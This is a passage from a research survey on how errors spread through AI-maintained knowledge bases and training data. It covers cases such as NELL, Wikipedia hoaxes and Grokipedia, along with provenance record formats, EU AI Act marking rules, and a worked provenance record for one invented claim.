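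The test also used whole traces. It shows that an answer is less reliable when empty circles dominate the reasoning, but it doesn't show that an individual statement beside an empty circle is more likely to be wrong. Flagging single claims in a knowledge base would require evidence of that.

To measure what the traces contribute, the researchers retrained the 600-million-parameter model without them. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed (41.8% against 42.2%), while accuracy on open questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Scores fell by 9.1 points on TruthfulQA and 10.0 on a test of nuclear science, but rose by 3.9 on a test with conflicting information. Recall of facts barely changed. Because the retraining removed all the reasoning along with the marks, it doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the marks.

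When asked about 600 subjects from outside its corpus, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer about 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects inside it. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time, though it had probably read about many of the subjects and was right more often when it answered. The SYNTH model may decline more often because 20% of its training questions called for a refusal or a cautious answer, which gave it examples of cautious wording rather than of source or confidence marks.

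It is still unknown whether marking a claim "uncertain" in the training text makes a model less likely to repeat it, which is the main question for a wiki. SYNTH shows that models can learn to produce confidence marks that have some relation to accuracy, but it doesn't answer this question. Researchers could test it by training three models on the same traces, one with the original circles, one with the circles deleted and one with them shuffled at random. If some of the marked claims were deliberately false, they could then count how often each model repeated the false claims.

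### Repetition against source labels

Source labels can also appear in a model's prompt, such as when retrieval software supplies passages from a wiki. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of such labels on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two short tables about the same invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution shifted the model's choice between the two details.

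The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then showed the models the social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once. All the models favoured the social media user's table, even though both copies came from the same user. Across the models, repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points.

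Showing two tables, each from a different user, had only a slightly larger effect, a shift of 34 points. But naming both users above a single table produced a shift of just 6 points, and the models still sided with the government. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources it had, whereas an editor weighing the evidence would give more weight to the number of sources.

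A model can know which source is better and still not use that knowledge. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates knowing from using, and Schuster and colleagues found the same gap. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked outright which source was more credible named the one it had not favoured when the sources conflicted. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order of preference.

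Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with an instruction to consider the sources. In the comparison between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to source types the model had not been trained on.

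These experiments changed prompts, so they don't show what repetition does in pretraining, where a model rarely sees two accounts of the same event side by side. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for judging sources, points out that a model in training can detect a contradiction only by comparing a document with what it has already learned, which has no clear attribution either. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents and found that models typically adopted false claims after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Repetition probably matters in training too, but the documents also differed from one another, which made the model apply the claims more widely.

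Rewriting methods like EntiGraph repeat claims on a large scale. If each passage has a record of the claim it derives from, the developer can limit how many versions of that claim enter the training file. Schuster and colleagues caution that removing duplicates is much harder in real collections than in their tables, and that it should take the sources into account. A "derived from" entry would make duplicates easier to remove. The limit would work even if the model ignored every label in the text.

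## Case reports of errors that circulated through knowledge bases

The experiments on labels and repetition used claims that researchers had invented or chosen, so the origin of each claim was known. In a working system, someone has to trace an error back through whatever records survive. The best-traced cases show that an error can leave a knowledge base and return with apparently stronger sourcing than it had before. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people write up the strange errors they notice, while an unknown number of ordinary errors go unnoticed.

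### NELL, a program that learned from its own beliefs

In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that read the web around the clock, stored simple facts and used them to learn to read better. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes a run of 67 days.

The team started NELL with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, and gave it 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed new facts. The first used two billion sentences of web text to learn phrases that indicate a fact, such as "mayor of X". The second extracted facts from lists and tables on web pages, the third classified phrases by their form, such as their last word, and the fourth learned rules for deriving new facts from stored ones.

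Software promoted a proposed fact to a "belief" if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The components then retrained on the enlarged stock of beliefs, so each round's output became part of the next round's training data. Judges later checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct in the sample | Wrong beliefs this implies |
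|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | About 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | About 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | About 32,700 |

With samples of this size, each percentage could be off by up to about ten points, but a fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be chance. The average for the whole run, 74%, does not show the fall, and a single sample from a whole wiki would not show a similar one.

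Carlson and colleagues trace one mistake from start to finish. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web sentences about browsers, the component that learns text patterns then picked up "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that websites leave on a computer. The component that judges a phrase by its form also gave it a high probability because it ends in "cookies". The two components agreed, so NELL added "persistent cookies" to its knowledge base as a baked good. The designers had wanted components whose errors were unrelated, so that two would rarely make the same mistake. Here the word "cookies" misled both, which made their agreement weak evidence.

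The first component's confidence score had a similar weakness. It was 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of learned phrases that pointed to the candidate. Four phrases gave a score of 0.94, which was enough to promote the candidate without support from any other component, even if NELL had learned all four from one mistaken belief.

Tom Mitchell, who led the project, described a worse series of errors to *The New York Times* in October 2010. NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. After processing a sentence about someone deleting cookies and another about deleting files, it classified files as probably baked goods too. Mitchell corrected the first error by hand and restarted that category.

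NELL's stored phrases and beliefs document these chains, but how much of the overall decline they explain has to be inferred. Carlson and colleagues say that the easiest facts came first and that mistakes taught the system to make more mistakes, but they don't separate the two effects. The decline also varied by category. In samples of 25, the accuracy of new card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero while their number rose from 584 to 2,472, largely because of casino spam. Accuracy for cities was still 96% at the end of the run.

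During the 67 days, people only approved or rejected the proposed rules, which took a few minutes per batch, and they rejected about 8%. One rejected rule would have classified any media company that was a blog as a New York newspaper. Nobody reviewed the phrases or the beliefs, and NELL never demoted a belief once it had promoted it. The team planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. Slides by Mitchell (2014) list "occasional interaction with human trainers" among NELL's inputs, when NELL held more than 70 million candidate beliefs. So little time can only matter if people spend it on phrases and rules, because rejecting a phrase like "X are enabled in" takes seconds and blocks everything it would have produced.

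NELL's design already called for keeping the evidence behind each belief, but a belief's status could only be raised. With a way to lower it and a record of which beliefs NELL had used to learn each phrase, a person could have retracted one belief and had software withdraw everything that depended on it.

### False statements that came back as sources

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He had made the name up after mistaking coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. Eric Randall reported in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from a university press had since used it. The nickname was still in the Wikipedia article, which by then cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as the source for it.

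Breves's admission and the article's edit history document how this loop began, and the citation documents how it ended, but how the name spread in between is inferred. None of the later writers is known to have said where the name came from, and some may have taken it from websites that had copied Wikipedia. Randall cites a web search that found no use of the name before the edit, which is convincing alongside the admission. Names are a further complication, because "Brazilian aardvark" becomes a real name for the coati if enough people use it.

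In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the ten first names in his German Wikipedia article. Within days, the tabloid *Bild*, the news site Spiegel Online and others had published all eleven names, and someone had offered the Spiegel Online article as proof when Wikipedia editors doubted the addition. The hoaxer then explained the trick on BILDblog, a site that criticises the press.

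Comparing dates would have raised suspicion in both cases. Wikipedia records when each sentence entered an article, and newspapers date their stories. A source published after a claim first appeared cannot be its origin. The source may still be good evidence, since an editor can add a true statement first and find an independent source later, but someone should check whether it copied the claim. The owner of a knowledge base could automate the comparison by storing the date each claim first appeared and the date its earliest source was published.

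A model that maintains a wiki could start the same loop without a hoaxer. When Karpathy's linting step finds a gap, the model may search the web to fill it. If the gap is a missing citation and the wiki is public, the search may return pages that copied the unsupported sentence from the wiki. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of such loops, but it includes only those that somebody caught.

### Small-language Wikipedias as training text

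In August 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had created more than 20,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia. Much of the text was English with altered spellings and words from an online dictionary. Two years earlier Google had released a multilingual version of BERT, a widely used language model, trained on 104 language editions of Wikipedia, including the Scots edition.

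This link between faulty pages and a model is unusually well documented. The page histories show who wrote what and when, so anyone with the snapshot Google used could count the teenager's sentences in it. The harm to the model is inferred, but it is likely, because if much of the Scots in a model's training data is not really Scots, the model has little else to learn the language from.

Machine translation has since made such pages much easier to produce. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted most of it. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of the articles, often with translation software, and one article gave Canada's population as 41. Volunteers working on Wikipedia editions in four African languages told Judah that 40% to 60% of the articles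 in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are the volunteers' estimates, not counts from a random sample.

Judah describes a loop in which developers train translation tools on Wikipedia, people use the tools to write more Wikipedia pages, and developers train the next tools on those pages. There is good evidence for each step separately. For some languages, Wikipedia is one of very few large sources of text, and anyone can read the bad translations on its pages. But the reporting doesn't show that particular pages made a particular tool worse, and tools for these languages would be weak anyway with so little training text. To measure the difference, a developer would have to train one tool with the machine-translated pages and another without them.

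Bad text in rare languages was common in training data before chatbots. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) reports a human review of samples from 205 single-language parts of five public datasets, most of them drawn from the web. At least 15 parts contained no usable text. Developers had released them labeled with the languages they were supposed to contain, apparently without having anyone who could read those languages check them.

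A verification record for these pages would need to include the checker's competence. The Scots articles had a human author who maintained them for years, so a "human-written" or even "human-checked" label would have been true but misleading. A record showing that no fluent speaker had checked them would have let a developer leave them out. Wikipedia's own translation tool tags the edits people make with it, but text pasted in from another translator has no such tag, and a plain-text copy for training leaves out the tags anyway.

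### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsensical phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in published research. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *The Conversation*, traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that extracted text from the scans had read across two columns and joined "vegetative" from one to "electron microscopy" from the other.

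They then tested language models by giving them fragments of the old papers to continue. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came later, still had the error. The links in the chain have very different support:

| Link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Scanning created the phrase | Documented, because the extracted text can be compared with the printed columns |
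| It reached papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019 | The papers exist, but a translation slip is a likelier cause than the scans |
| Models learned it | Documented by the tests, though the place they learned it from is inferred |
| Models passed it on to later papers | Inferred |

The second link involves Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, so the phrase probably has two independent origins, and someone who looked only at the papers might miss one. For the third link, Snoswell and colleagues suspect Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but developers haven't published enough about their training data to confirm or rule this out.

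They counted 22 papers on Google Scholar that contained the phrase. Some authors may have used a chatbot, and others may have copied earlier papers or made the translation error themselves. A statement about which tools the authors used would help distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page would have exposed the original error at once. The excerpt record has to give the location on the page, so that a checker can see that the two words are in different columns. A link to the file would not have been enough, because the file contains both words. If the same software had moved a date from one column to the next, the result would have looked normal, and probably nobody would have traced it.

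### Grokipedia in late 2026

Grokipedia is the largest public AI-maintained knowledge base. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in October 2025, and its site map lists 5.9 million pages. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Grok copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia, as Wikipedia's licence allows, and added material from elsewhere on the web.

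Grokipedia readers suggest changes through a form instead of editing pages directly. According to ThePrint, the AI is then supposed to review each suggestion and mark it approved, rejected or implemented. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", made 57.8% of all the requests in the data. Because a model writes the pages, proposes most of the changes and reviews them, an error in what it learned could pass all three stages.

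Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in late April 2026 (DiResta and Robertson, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether the AI was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested adding the plain fact that SpaceX had gone public on June 12. Other users had already suggested it, and all the requests were still pending. DiResta and Robertson then found that none of the most popular pages had changed in more than three months. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

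Readers had no easy way to notice that maintenance had stopped, because nothing on the pages showed it. A "last checked" date on each claim, set only when the claim is checked, would have made the halt visible within days, including to any developer who collected the pages that summer.

#### Errors and sources

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined two Grokipedia articles with his name in the title. One says the journalist had a career in minor league baseball and managed the Chicago White Sox for a time. That career belonged to a different Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The other article is about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Wikipedia's 700-word article on Adair has no errors, compared with the four it would have at the same rate.

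Both Grokipedia articles bore the label "fact-checked by Grok", but the label doesn't show which statements Grok checked, what it checked them against, or when. Adair classed only seven of the 32 errors as inventions, so a search for made-up facts would have missed most of them. The baseball article also needed an identifier showing which Bill Adair each source is about, because the article would have been wrong even if every sentence matched its source.

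A Grokipedia error about Renée DiResta can be traced back through earlier sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she writes that the original entry accused a research team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She denies this, attributes the figure to the "Twitter Files", a series of reports based on the company's internal documents, and names the commentator whom Grokipedia used as its source. Grokipedia's citation documents only the last step, from the commentator to the entry. The earlier steps rest on the account of DiResta, who is an interested party. A "derived from" entry would have led a checker past the commentator to the original claim and the team's reply.

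DiResta also quotes an audit that Alexios Mantzarlis published in the newsletter Indicator. In the audit, nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles compared relied on "blacklisted" sources, against 2.0% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors compiled the blacklist, so Wikipedia could be expected to do well by it, which weakens the comparison. But a source can be blacklisted for fabricating information, and such a source is just as unreliable when Grokipedia cites it.

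Slant is harder to count than errors. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that read as if more conservative authors had written them, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates differences between politicians rather than simply favouring one party. A model trained on these biographies could learn the exaggeration even if every sentence had a sound citation, and records attached to individual claims would not reveal it.

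#### The case for Grokipedia

Musk argues that Wikipedia leans left and that a machine can write something more complete and better balanced. Posztos found little support for the claim of better balance, but also found no extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money.

The argument about coverage is stronger, and Adair, who would give the prose a D, accepts part of it. Grokipedia finds details on obscure web pages that Wikipedia's volunteers haven't reached. Wikipedia's article on Adair is accurate but dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of the journalist's work. Adair can't fix it because Wikipedia forbids people to edit their own biographies. A model could help overworked volunteers find such gaps. Speed is another advantage, since Grokipedia used to resolve most suggestions within minutes. These advantages depend on access to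 many sources and quick processing, neither of which requires publishing a sentence before anyone has checked it.

#### From Grokipedia into other models

Chatbots already use Grokipedia as a source. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited it nine times in answers to a little over a dozen questions. The same month, *The Verge* reported that the marketing company Ahrefs had found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or roughly 2%. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also cited Grokipedia, but less often. These citations are evidence of reuse through search, which leaves a link that readers can follow.

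In June 2025, four months before Grokipedia launched, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Grokipedia looks like a first version of that corpus, but the plan doesn't prove that any Grok model has trained on it. There is also no proof that other companies have used it, although crawlers can collect its pages. In a discussion at Lawfare, DiResta raised the question of whether Grokipedia enters training data.

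If Grok did train on it, the summer's halt would matter more than the 32 errors in one article, because a model trained on pages from August would learn information that was current only to April, with no date to show that.

### A wiki that agents built from company files

In the most favourable recent case, the AI company Anthropic had agents build a wiki from company documents. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents the case as part of a study of how agents can keep what they learn between sessions.

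A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), explains the arrangement. The bottom layer holds raw records of what users asked and what the agent did and saw. Above it are the agent's notes, then a wiki that links material by topic. The top layer holds a few facts that the agent receives at the start of every session. Between sessions, a process called dreaming reviews past records, corrects errors, removes duplicates and connects pages. Unlike Karpathy's linting, dreaming can check a doubtful note against the record it came from.

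Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, gives a second result, from questions about mergers that required facts from several documents. The scores are the share of the grading criteria that the answers met:

| Questions | Search alone | With a wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 25 questions on company documents | 53% | 61% |
| Questions about mergers | 73% | 87% |

The gain of 8 points on 25 questions amounts to about two questions, so it could easily shrink or grow if the test were repeated. The wiki brought no clear benefit where one document usually held the answer, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. This agrees with Cochran's comparison, in which the wiki was best at connecting findings across papers.

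Kumar (2026) disputes the value of the upper layers in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reporting that an agent does better searching its own raw logs than using specialised memory systems, and that dreaming adds nothing over those logs when the model is strong. Kumar writes for the company Hatchery, which has a product to promote, and these tests cover an agent's past activity, whereas a merger question draws on documents by many people. But if Kumar is right, owners may need machine-written summaries less and raw records more as models improve.

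Another of Anthropic's tests shows the effect of outside correction. An agent answered a series of questions from a database, starting a new session for each. After every answer, it received the correct solution and could leave notes. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with its notes and 0.655 without them. Like the perfect verifier that Sheen and Zhou analysed, the solutions provided information that the agent didn't have. An ordinary wiki has no supply of correct answers, so its corrections must come from the sources.

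Notes did harm when the agent saved a guess as if it were a finding. In one experiment that Lorica describes, an agent kept following the wrong path because of an incorrect note about a location, until an offline review caught the error. The agent had no reason to doubt the note, because it looked like any other. A field marking each note as "observed" or "assumed" would have given the agent a reason to check first. Lorica adds that older models sometimes had to be told to test their assumptions and save only verified findings, so a wiki's rules file may need to include these instructions for some models but not others.

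Lorica also describes a contract task in which several agents updated a shared table at the same time and overwrote each other's work. Only 41 of the 57 required facts survived. A rebuilt version, with one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, kept all 57. Because both changes were made together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Separate pages would explain why the overwriting stopped, and a version history would have shown which agent deleted the 16 missing facts. Exact quotations help with a different error, changed terms, which a text search of the contract would reveal.

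## Existing record formats and one claim carried through them

Standard formats already exist for version histories, exact quotations and most other details that a knowledge base might record. But specifications and prototypes don't show that people will record these details, and scholars' neglect of TEI's certainty markup is some reason to doubt that they will.

### Formats for single statements

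In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing where things came from. It has three basic categories: entities (things such as a scan or a sentence), activities (such as summarising) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). Fixed relations connect them. For the first version of the bridge page, the record might be:

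```
sentence          wasDerivedFrom      engineer's report
sentence          wasGeneratedBy      summarising run
summarising run   used                scan of the report
summarising run   wasAssociatedWith   language model
language model    actedOnBehalfOf     owner of the wiki
```

The last line names someone answerable for the model's work. PROV also has narrower relations for quotations, revisions and primary sources, but it has no standard field for a quotation's position on the page or for a checker's verdict. An owner could record a check as another activity but would have to invent terms for the result, and other owners would probably choose different ones.

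A nanopublication packages a single scientific assertion so that others can cite it separately. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, describes its contents as the assertion, its provenance, and details of the package itself, such as who created it and when. More than 10 million nanopublications are publicly available, many of them in the life sciences.

The format is designed for assertions that each come from one source. If ten papers support a link between a gene and a cancer and two dispute it, a standard nanopublication cannot list all twelve. In one example, a program combined several papers and concluded that the gene ANP32A suppresses tumours in pancreatic cancer. The nanopublication's provenance part mentions literature "from different sources" but links only to the database's home page, so a reader can't use it to find the papers.

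The 2025 extension by Menotti and colleagues adds an optional part that lists each source of evidence, whether it supports or conflicts with the assertion, and how reliable it seems. Older nanopublications remain valid. The team has published 197,511 assertions in this form. In a second test, three language models judged 45,649 of them, and the team stored each verdict under the model's name. Each source would also need a record of where it got the finding, since some papers may have taken it from others.

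Wikidata, the fact database that volunteers and bots maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores statements such as "Corvane Bridge, inception, 1884". Editors can attach references to each statement and add qualifiers, for example to record that the date is only presumed. Every statement has a rank. "Preferred" marks the best or most current value, "normal" is the default, and "deprecated" marks a value that editors consider wrong but want to keep on record. If an old guidebook gives 1834, keeping that date as a deprecated statement with a reason can stop the next editor from adding it again.

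Ranks help software choose between values, but they don't show whether anyone checked a reference. The rank "normal" covers both a carefully checked date and one that a bot imported a minute ago. Some references list only a Wikipedia edition as the source. Wikidata also offers a reduced download that includes only the best-ranked statements and leaves out their qualifiers and references. A developer who uses it gets the bridge's date with no indication that the date is in doubt or where it came from.

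### Signed files and dataset descriptions

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed content credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI system attaches a manifest to a file. The manifest describes how the file was made or changed and can list the files that went into it. It also contains a hash of the content and a digital signature, so software can detect later changes and identify the signer.

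In C2PA, a "claim" is the signed statement about a file, not a statement within its content. A valid signature on a wiki page would show who issued the page and that nobody has altered it since, even if every date in it was wrong. The standard suits photographs and videos better than text, because people copy sentences out of files without copying the manifest.

Croissant, which the industry and academic consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a format for describing machine learning datasets. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, creators, licence and files, and records what each column contains in a form software can read, so a developer can load an unfamiliar dataset without guessing its structure. Croissant can describe a column called "verification status", but somebody has to fill in the results. If the owner exports only the text of the pages, even a good description of the dataset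 contains no information about the bridge's date.

### Tracking a source into the training file

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained model keeps no link to its sources by default. The link often disappears even earlier, when software converts documents into tokens and packs them into large binary files. Common tools for this step keep the boundaries between documents but discard the information about who wrote them.

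*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a system that preserves this information. The system computes a hash of each record, usually one line of a data file, and stores the hash with the record's sources and their authors. For packed files, it stores the number of tokens from each document, in order. If the first three documents have 900, 1,200 and 400 tokens, the fourth starts at token 2,501.

The system is mainly for finding text by people who want their work removed from a training set. Xue tested it on Chinese Wikipedia. One contributor had worked on 99 of the 10,000 pages in the sample. A developer who knew only that the dataset contained this person's work would have to delete all 10,000 pages, 101 times as many as necessary.

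Another contributor in the sample, InternetArchiveBot, is a program that mainly repairs dead links, and it had edited 7,953 pages. Withdrawing its contributions would remove nearly 80% of the sample, because each record was a whole page and all its contributors had equal standing. A wiki's owner who wanted to withdraw one wrong date would have the same problem, because a record for each page would identify far too much text.

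OriginBlame passes on authorship that somebody has already recorded and does not try to discover it. Xue lists five limitations:

- Users can't add the records to an existing dataset afterwards.
- The only ready-made tool for reading sources is for wikis that use Wikipedia's software.
- The system records the link from the original source to the final output, but none of the steps between them.
- Its search index needs rebuilding when the data change.
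- The test of removing text from a trained model ran only once per setting, with one model, one collection and three contributors.

The third limitation matters most for a wiki. The record could link a training passage to the engineer's report, but it wouldn't show which revision of the page removed the word "probably".

Editing also breaks the links, because any change to a record changes its hash. After Xue edited 10% of the lines, deleted 5% and added 5%, exact matching recovered 85–87% of the links. A second step, which looks for lines with similar meanings, raised this to 96–98%. But a line matched by similarity inherits the old line's sources. If somebody changed 1884 to 1834, the sentence would probably still match, and the record would attribute the wrong date to the engineer. Claims recovered by similarity should therefore go back to "unchecked".

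Finding text in a training file is also easier than removing its effects from a model. Xue tried to make a small model forget particular contributors' text. With the more effective of two methods, forgetting the text identified by precise records damaged the model's fit to other text less than forgetting random selections of the same size. Yet the model could still complete 50–88% of the targeted answers from partial prompts, compared with 76% before the forgetting. Records are therefore most useful before training, when a developer can leave a claim out.

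### What European Union law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The mark has to show that a model produced or altered the content. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), providers don't have to keep a full history of the content's origin and changes. A model's summary of the engineer's report needs a mark, and so does a paraphrase that goes beyond light correction. AI translations are exempt, although repeated translation can badly damage facts, as the broken-telephone experiment showed. Text that passes only between machines and that no person sees is also exempt. A wiki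 that agents write solely for other agents might therefore need no mark, but its text could still enter training data.

Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science, have a separate duty to label it visibly unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, so a spelling check doesn't count. That would also be a good minimum for a "checked by a person" status. But readers may be unable to tell a reviewed, unlabelled page from one that a person wrote.

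A code of practice published in June 2026 gives companies one way to comply with the Act. It is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must combine at least two marking techniques where necessary, because no single technique is good enough. One of these techniques is signed metadata, and IPTC (2026), the technical standards body for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for it. The metadata must show whether a model made or altered the content, but details of the content's origin are optional.

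Another technique is watermarking, which for text usually means a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The pattern can survive when somebody copies the text without its metadata. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and gives only specialists access to it. Even perfect detection would show only that a model wrote the sentence about the bridge.

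The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily crawled web domains and the use of synthetic data. A large wiki might appear in the summary as a domain name. Neither the marking rules nor the summary template requires anyone to record whether a particular claim has a source or whether that source supports it.

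### Statuses in working wikis

LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, has a tool called OpenWiki that uses a model to write documentation for program code. *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki* (Francis, 2026) explains that when the model writes a page, it also lists the page's factual claims and the lines of code that support them. For example, it might list the claim that the program retries failed tasks three times by default, with a link to lines 393–404 of a particular file. OpenWiki records which version of those lines the model used.

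Before each update, the software compares the recorded versions with the current code. If the lines have changed, the claim is stale, though it may still be true. It stays stale until the model rechecks it and confirms or corrects it. Finding stale claims requires no model calls, so it stays fast with thousands of claims.

LangChain tested OpenWiki by replaying the history of a code repository with and without these records, then grading 2,000 claims from each version:

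| Result | Without claim records | With claim records |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the current code | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| True earlier, now outdated | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Never true | 0.7% | 0% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Using the records removed most of the outdated claims. However, the company was testing its own product, and Francis doesn't say who or what graded the claims. Code is also an unusually suitable subject because it changes often and most questions about it can be settled by checking the code itself. The engineer's report will never change, so a misreading of it would never become stale. Historical wikis need an initial check against the source and another when new evidence appears.

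Longterm Wiki, another AI-maintained knowledge base, records the result of a check as confirmed, contradicted or undecidable. The status "undecidable" would suit a claim about the exact day the bridge first carried traffic, since the toll book is lost.

Another set of statuses records whether the knowledge base currently accepts a claim. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes six: candidate, admitted, rejected, superseded, retracted and contested. A retracted claim stays on record so that nobody adds it again by mistake. These statuses need their own field, because a claim can be admitted, confirmed by a check in March and stale since June, and a single "status" field could record only one of those facts.

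Zappa also proposes that each claim include the conditions under which it holds. Two databases may report different sugar molecules at the same place on a protein. The reports contradict each other if the samples came from the same organism and tissue, but otherwise both may be right. Similarly, "the bridge opened in 1884" and "the bridge opened in 1885" can both be true if the first refers to traffic and the second to a ceremony. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet written its standard list of conditions. Choosing the wrong conditions would leave real contradictions undetected.

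### A full record for one claim

None of these formats has ready-made fields for everything that happened to the bridge's date. An invented history shows what a full record would need.

On 4 March 2026, a model reads a scan of the engineer's report and writes "The Corvane Bridge opened in autumn 1884." Software fills in much of the record, since it already has the scan's hash, the model's version and the list of documents in the context window. The model supplies the supporting excerpt, and the software confirms that those words are in the saved text. The claim starts with the status "unchecked".

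On 10 March an archivist compares the sentence with the paper report. The report gives the date, but for first traffic rather than an opening, and with the word "probably", so the archivist records the result as "partial". The model corrects the sentence, which returns it to "unchecked", and the archivist then approves the new wording.

In May the model ingests the tourist leaflet. The leaflet misspells a contractor's name exactly as the report does, so the archivist records it as a descendant of the report. In June the archive replaces the scan with a sharper one. The new file has a different hash, which makes the claim stale until a model from another developer finds the excerpt in the new scan and confirms that it supports the sentence. By September the record is:

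| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No. 417, wording 2: "The Corvane Bridge probably carried its first traffic in autumn 1884." |
| Source version | Engineer's report, 1931, second scan; hash begins 7c1e |
| Excerpt | "probably carried its first traffic in the autumn of 1884" |
| Position | Page 12, lines 8–9, with coordinates on the image |
| Type of link | Quotation with small changes |
| Writer | Model A, version 3, on behalf of the wiki's owner; only the report in context |
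| Checks | 10 March, archivist, against the paper: wording 1 partial, wording 2 supported. 9 June, Model B, against the second scan: supported |
| Doubt in the source | The engineer wrote "probably"; that year's toll book is lost |
| Doubt in the reading | Third digit of the year smudged in the first scan, clear on paper |
| Descent | Leaflet derives from the report; one known independent source |
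| Changes | 10 March: "opened" corrected to "carried its first traffic", "probably" restored. 9 June: new scan |

The type of link follows GenProve's labels, and the note on the smudged digit follows the InterPARES rule that a keeper should document a copy's defects. The two kinds of doubt have separate rows because a better scan can remove only the doubt about the digit.

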